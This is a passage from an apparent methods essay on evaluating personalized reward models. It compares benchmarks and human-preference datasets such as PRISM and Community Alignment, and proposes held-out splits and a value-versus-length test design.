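*Personalized RewardBench* is based more closely on real people. Each of its 2,830 pairs starts from a question by a different user and a list of what that user wanted from the answer. An AI system wrote one response that met these wishes and one that avoided them. In the main tests, the reward models were not given the user's past posts, so the question was their only information about the user. The best model still scored between 72% and 76%, depending on the subject. The paper attributes this to a partial overlap between individual wishes and what people want in general. Human raters also found the preferred responses more helpful overall (about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6), so a model could sometimes choose correctly by judging general quality alone.

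The table compares these four benchmarks with the two datasets of human choices, PRISM and Community Alignment.

| | Annotator identity | Demographics | Country | Issue labels | Usual split | Splits the data permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | no | no | no | six skills, no issues | all used for testing | by skill |
| RM-Bench | no | no | no | four domains, no issues | all used for testing | by domain or style |
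| RMGAP | no | no | no | four domains, no issues | all used for testing | by domain or style |
| Personalized RewardBench | one user per pair | none described | none described | three broad subjects | all used for testing | by user or subject |
| PRISM | yes | yes | birth and residence | 22 topics, covering 70% of opening messages | varies by study | by person, group, region, topic or chatbot |
| Community Alignment | yes | yes | five countries | no | varies by study | by person, group, country or language; by issue after labeling |

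When researchers do divide a benchmark, they usually divide it by case. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, takes 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 for development and tests on the other 1,263.

A benchmark without annotator identities can't test generalization to new people. In RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and RMGAP, no individual's preference determines the right answer, so there is no person to hold out. HH-RLHF contains people's actual choices but doesn't identify who made them, so a researcher can't keep all of one annotator's choices out of training. Recruiting a separate team for the test would keep training annotators out of it, but without identities the researcher still couldn't tell whether the model fails on a few people or makes occasional mistakes on everyone.

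This gap extends beyond reward models. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites an earlier review that found only a few datasets reported who the annotators were, though more such datasets have appeared since.

### Countries, groups and issues

None of the six resources has a standard split that withholds a country, a demographic group or an issue. Studies that use PRISM usually withhold some people but keep others from the same countries in the training data, as Oh and colleagues did.

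Testing only on countries from the training data can miss that a model has memorized each country's majority position. Such a model will predict people's choices badly in a new country where most people take the other side, as in the earlier example of the religious minority and euthanasia.

The second missing split tests identified annotators on a new issue. The model would have to predict an annotator's choices on euthanasia, for example, from that person's choices on other issues. Clymer and colleagues withheld whole categories of material, but most of their pairs had an agreed right answer. Bakker and colleagues withheld political topics, but gave the reward model each participant's opinion on the question. Neither test would detect a personalized model that has memorized which side each type of person takes on each training issue.

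PRISM's topics are only a rough substitute for issues. "Discussions on Abortion" covers an issue people take sides on, but "Managing Relationships" is too broad to count as one. Participants also chose their own subjects, and Kirk and colleagues found that Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region. Withholding abortion would therefore remove a larger share of the American data than of any other region's, and a drop in accuracy could partly result from that loss.

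Withholding a country and an issue together would catch a model that can handle either one being new but not both. PRISM is too small to do this for single countries. A typical country outside the UK and US has about 27 participants, who would have had around 145 conversations. If their conversations were spread over topics as in the full dataset, only about five would concern any one topic. A researcher would have to withhold a whole region and several related topics instead.

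### Later years and unfamiliar chatbots

A reward model also has to predict choices people make after its training data were collected. Without a test on later choices, nobody would notice that it still relies on outdated connections between opinions.

Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment allows a clean test of whether learned preferences hold over time. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in a single month, from November 22 to December 22, 2023. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in two waves about five months apart, but they recruited different groups for each wave, so a drop in accuracy between them could come from the new people rather than the passage of time.

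Training on one dataset and testing on another changes even more at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model on pairs of responses from the four datasets used to train it and from two others, including PRISM. Three people estimated how many out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.73 on the training datasets and 0.38 on the new ones. The prompts, the people and the chatbots all differed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The drop is also uncertain because the test used only 25 pairs per dataset. On PRISM alone the correlation was 0.47, the same as on one of the training datasets.

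PRISM is better suited to the test on unfamiliar chatbots that Verhoeven and colleagues recommend. If a researcher withheld seven of its 21 chatbots from training, and all 21 appeared equally often, 43% of opening-message pairs would compare two familiar chatbots, 47% a familiar and a withheld one, and 10% two withheld ones. The 8,011 conversations contain at most about 48,000 such pairs, which leaves up to 20,800 for training and 4,800 for the strictest test, where both chatbots are withheld. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, the researcher would compare the result with that of a model trained on the same number of pairs from all 21 chatbots.

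Without this test, a model that recognizes popular chatbots by their style can appear to judge the content of their responses. This becomes a practical problem as soon as a developer releases a chatbot with a different style.

### Pairs that set values against style

RM-Bench separates correctness from style, and researchers could use the same design for values. Liu and colleagues made three versions of each correct and each incorrect response: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the three hard comparisons, the incorrect response is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model that judges content should score well on all nine. Even the leading models Liu and colleagues tested averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

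In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

In a test of values, the two responses in each pair would express different priorities, and the annotator's choice would be used in place of a correct answer. Ordinary methods of generating responses rarely produce such pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one expressing traditional values. Prompting the models to write responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%.

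They also published 60 everyday prompts with responses selected to express opposing values. For a wedding speech, one response recommends honoring the community that supported the couple, and another recommends speaking from personal experience. A researcher could write a short and a long version of each and ask people to choose among them. Without these comparisons, the shortness model from the earlier example can pass every other split.

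PRISM's design makes it harder to study whether reward models use length as a shortcut. Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to keep responses to 50 words or fewer to reduce the influence of length on ratings. Longer responses still scored higher and refusals scored lower, but the features the study examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores. A reward model trained on these short responses might still favor length when judging responses of several hundred words, and no split of PRISM could show this.

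### People outside online panels

PRISM's participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and a data-labeling company recruited Community Alignment's annotators. Every split of these datasets therefore compares one group of people who do paid tasks online with another.

The difference could matter because the work suits some people better than others. Zhang and colleagues report that many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English for everyone, including people who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, and they warn that the results may not represent places where English isn't spoken. A reward model could learn the tastes of people who are comfortable with English and with such software, and it would score just as well on new annotators from the same source.

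To test whether the recruitment method affects accuracy, a researcher could recruit a few hundred chatbot users by post or in person, in a country that is already in the data. These users would judge responses to some of the 2,582 Community Alignment prompts that already have at least ten judgments. The prompts, responses and country would stay the same, so if the researcher also matched the new and original groups on age and education, a drop in accuracy would point to the recruitment method.

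### A full test on Community Alignment

The following design combines several of these splits to test whether a personalized reward model predicts people's choices from a value or from their taste in length. The value is a preference for traditional over secular responses, because Zhang and colleagues built an AI judge that can label responses on this dimension. The judge matched existing human labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

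Annotators wrote the opening message in 27,961 of the dataset's 90,256 conversations. Suppose half of these, about 14,000, concern one of ten issues, spread evenly across issues and people. The researcher would then proceed as follows:

1. Have a language model label the issues, and check a sample by hand.
2. Withhold two issues, such as how strictly to raise children and who should care for elderly parents. Remove every training conversation that touches on them, including those that began with a ready-made prompt.
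3. Withhold everyone in India and a random fifth of the annotators in the other four countries.
4. Train the model on the remaining conversations, including the training annotators' everyday ones.
5. Fit the model to ten everyday choices from each new person, then test it on that person's choices about the issues.

The table gives the expected number of conversations about the ten issues in each cell.

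| | Eight training issues | Two withheld issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,929 training annotators | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 482 new annotators, same four countries | 1,500 | 370 |
| 1,192 annotators in India | 3,700 | 930 |

A tenth of the first cell would be the random-split baseline. India is a useful country to withhold because some of its annotators worked in English, as the Americans did. Results for those annotators would show the effect of a new population without a change of language.

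The decisive comparison uses pairs of responses in which one is more traditional, the other is more secular, and one is clearly longer. The researcher infers from each person's everyday choices whether they lean traditional or secular and whether they prefer long or short responses. For some pairs, both preferences favor the same response. For others they conflict, as when someone who prefers traditional and short responses chooses between a long traditional one and a short secular one.

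Suppose people follow their value 75% of the time, whatever the length. The two explanations then predict different accuracies:

| | Value and length agree | Value and length conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the value | 75% | 75% |
| Model that uses length | 75% | 25% |

If the leanings agree in 80% of the pairs, the model that uses length scores 65% overall, which could be mistaken for modest success. Scoring the conflicting pairs separately reveals that the model relies on length.

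Three controls would help to interpret the result:

- **A swap control.** The researcher swaps people within the same country, so that knowing the country can't explain a drop in accuracy.
- **A model that gets only country and political orientation.** If it does equally well, political loyalty could explain the result without any value. This control is weak in India, where 37% of annotators declined to give an orientation or said they didn't think of themselves in those terms.
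- **A model trained on the withheld issues too.** It shows how predictable people's choices on those issues are. The researcher also has to check that these choices follow people's earlier leanings.

The 930 conversations in the last cell yield about 7,200 pairs, since conversations in this dataset contain about 2.6 choices on average and each choice among four responses gives three pairs. If a quarter of those pairs compare a traditional response with a secular one, and the leanings conflict in a fifth of that quarter, about 360 pairs remain. That is enough to distinguish 75% from 25%, but too few to compare the two issues or the two languages reliably. Among new annotators from the other four countries, only about 140 such pairs would remain.

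More data of the same kind would not remove the other limits. India is one country, so the result would be weak evidence about countries in general. A version of Llama wrote every response, so the test can't cover unfamiliar chatbots. Zhang and colleagues don't report asking anyone to judge the same responses twice, so the noise ceiling is unknown. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people contradicted themselves as often when choosing between two responses, and everyone were equally consistent on every pair, the ceiling would be about 85%.

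### Cost, privacy and wider data collection

Researchers often reject better tests as too expensive. Padmakumar and colleagues considered asking several people to judge each pair in existing datasets, but called the cost prohibitive and had a language model simulate the judgments instead. They acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can represent people's differences. Simulated judgments are particularly unsuitable for testing generalization, because the simulating model may share the reward model's errors.

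Many of the missing splits need no new judgments. Withholding a region or seven chatbots from PRISM requires only some extra training. New data can also be affordable if the test is small. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £15,750 for all 1,500 participants, before platform fees and staff time. An hour's work by 300 people would cost £2,700 at that rate, and between $8,400 and $27,000 at Community Alignment's rates of $28 to $90 an hour.

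Privacy is a harder problem because an annotator ID links everything a person said about religion, family and politics, and a rare combination of demographics may reveal who they are. PRISM uses pseudonyms, and its terms forbid attempts to identify participants, but Kirk and colleagues accept that risks remain.

Researchers could test on new people without access to individual IDs, however. The dataset's owner could assign each annotator at random to one of ten groups and release only the group number. Researchers could then train on nine groups and test on the tenth, with no person in both, and the group number wouldn't reveal which conversations came from the same person. This would rule out few-shot adaptation and any analysis of how accuracy varies between people. To allow those, the owner could keep the test data private and run other researchers' models on it.

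The most serious objection is that developers don't need to extrapolate, because they can collect choices from every group they serve. For countries and large demographic groups, this is largely right. If a company is launching a chatbot in Brazil, asking Brazilians is better than testing whether a model trained on Italians' choices can predict theirs. Kirk and colleagues found that choosing a chatbot based on one group's ratings alone tends to leave people outside that group less satisfied.

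But collecting data from every group soon becomes impossible as the groups get narrower. Community Alignment's categories for country, age, gender, education and political orientation allow 2,100 combinations, and it has 3,603 annotators. Ten issues would raise that to 21,000 combinations, more than the 14,000 conversations assumed in the design above. Recruitment also falls short of its targets. Zhang and colleagues tried to match each country's AI users on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but had to give up on education even after a second wave of recruitment.

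The objection fails for issues that don't exist yet. No developer can collect choices about a future law or medical treatment, but users will ask about it as soon as it is in the news. Developers can prepare by keeping in touch with the annotators who supplied their training data. When a new issue arises, they can ask a few hundred of these annotators to judge responses about it, then score the existing reward model on those choices before using any for training.
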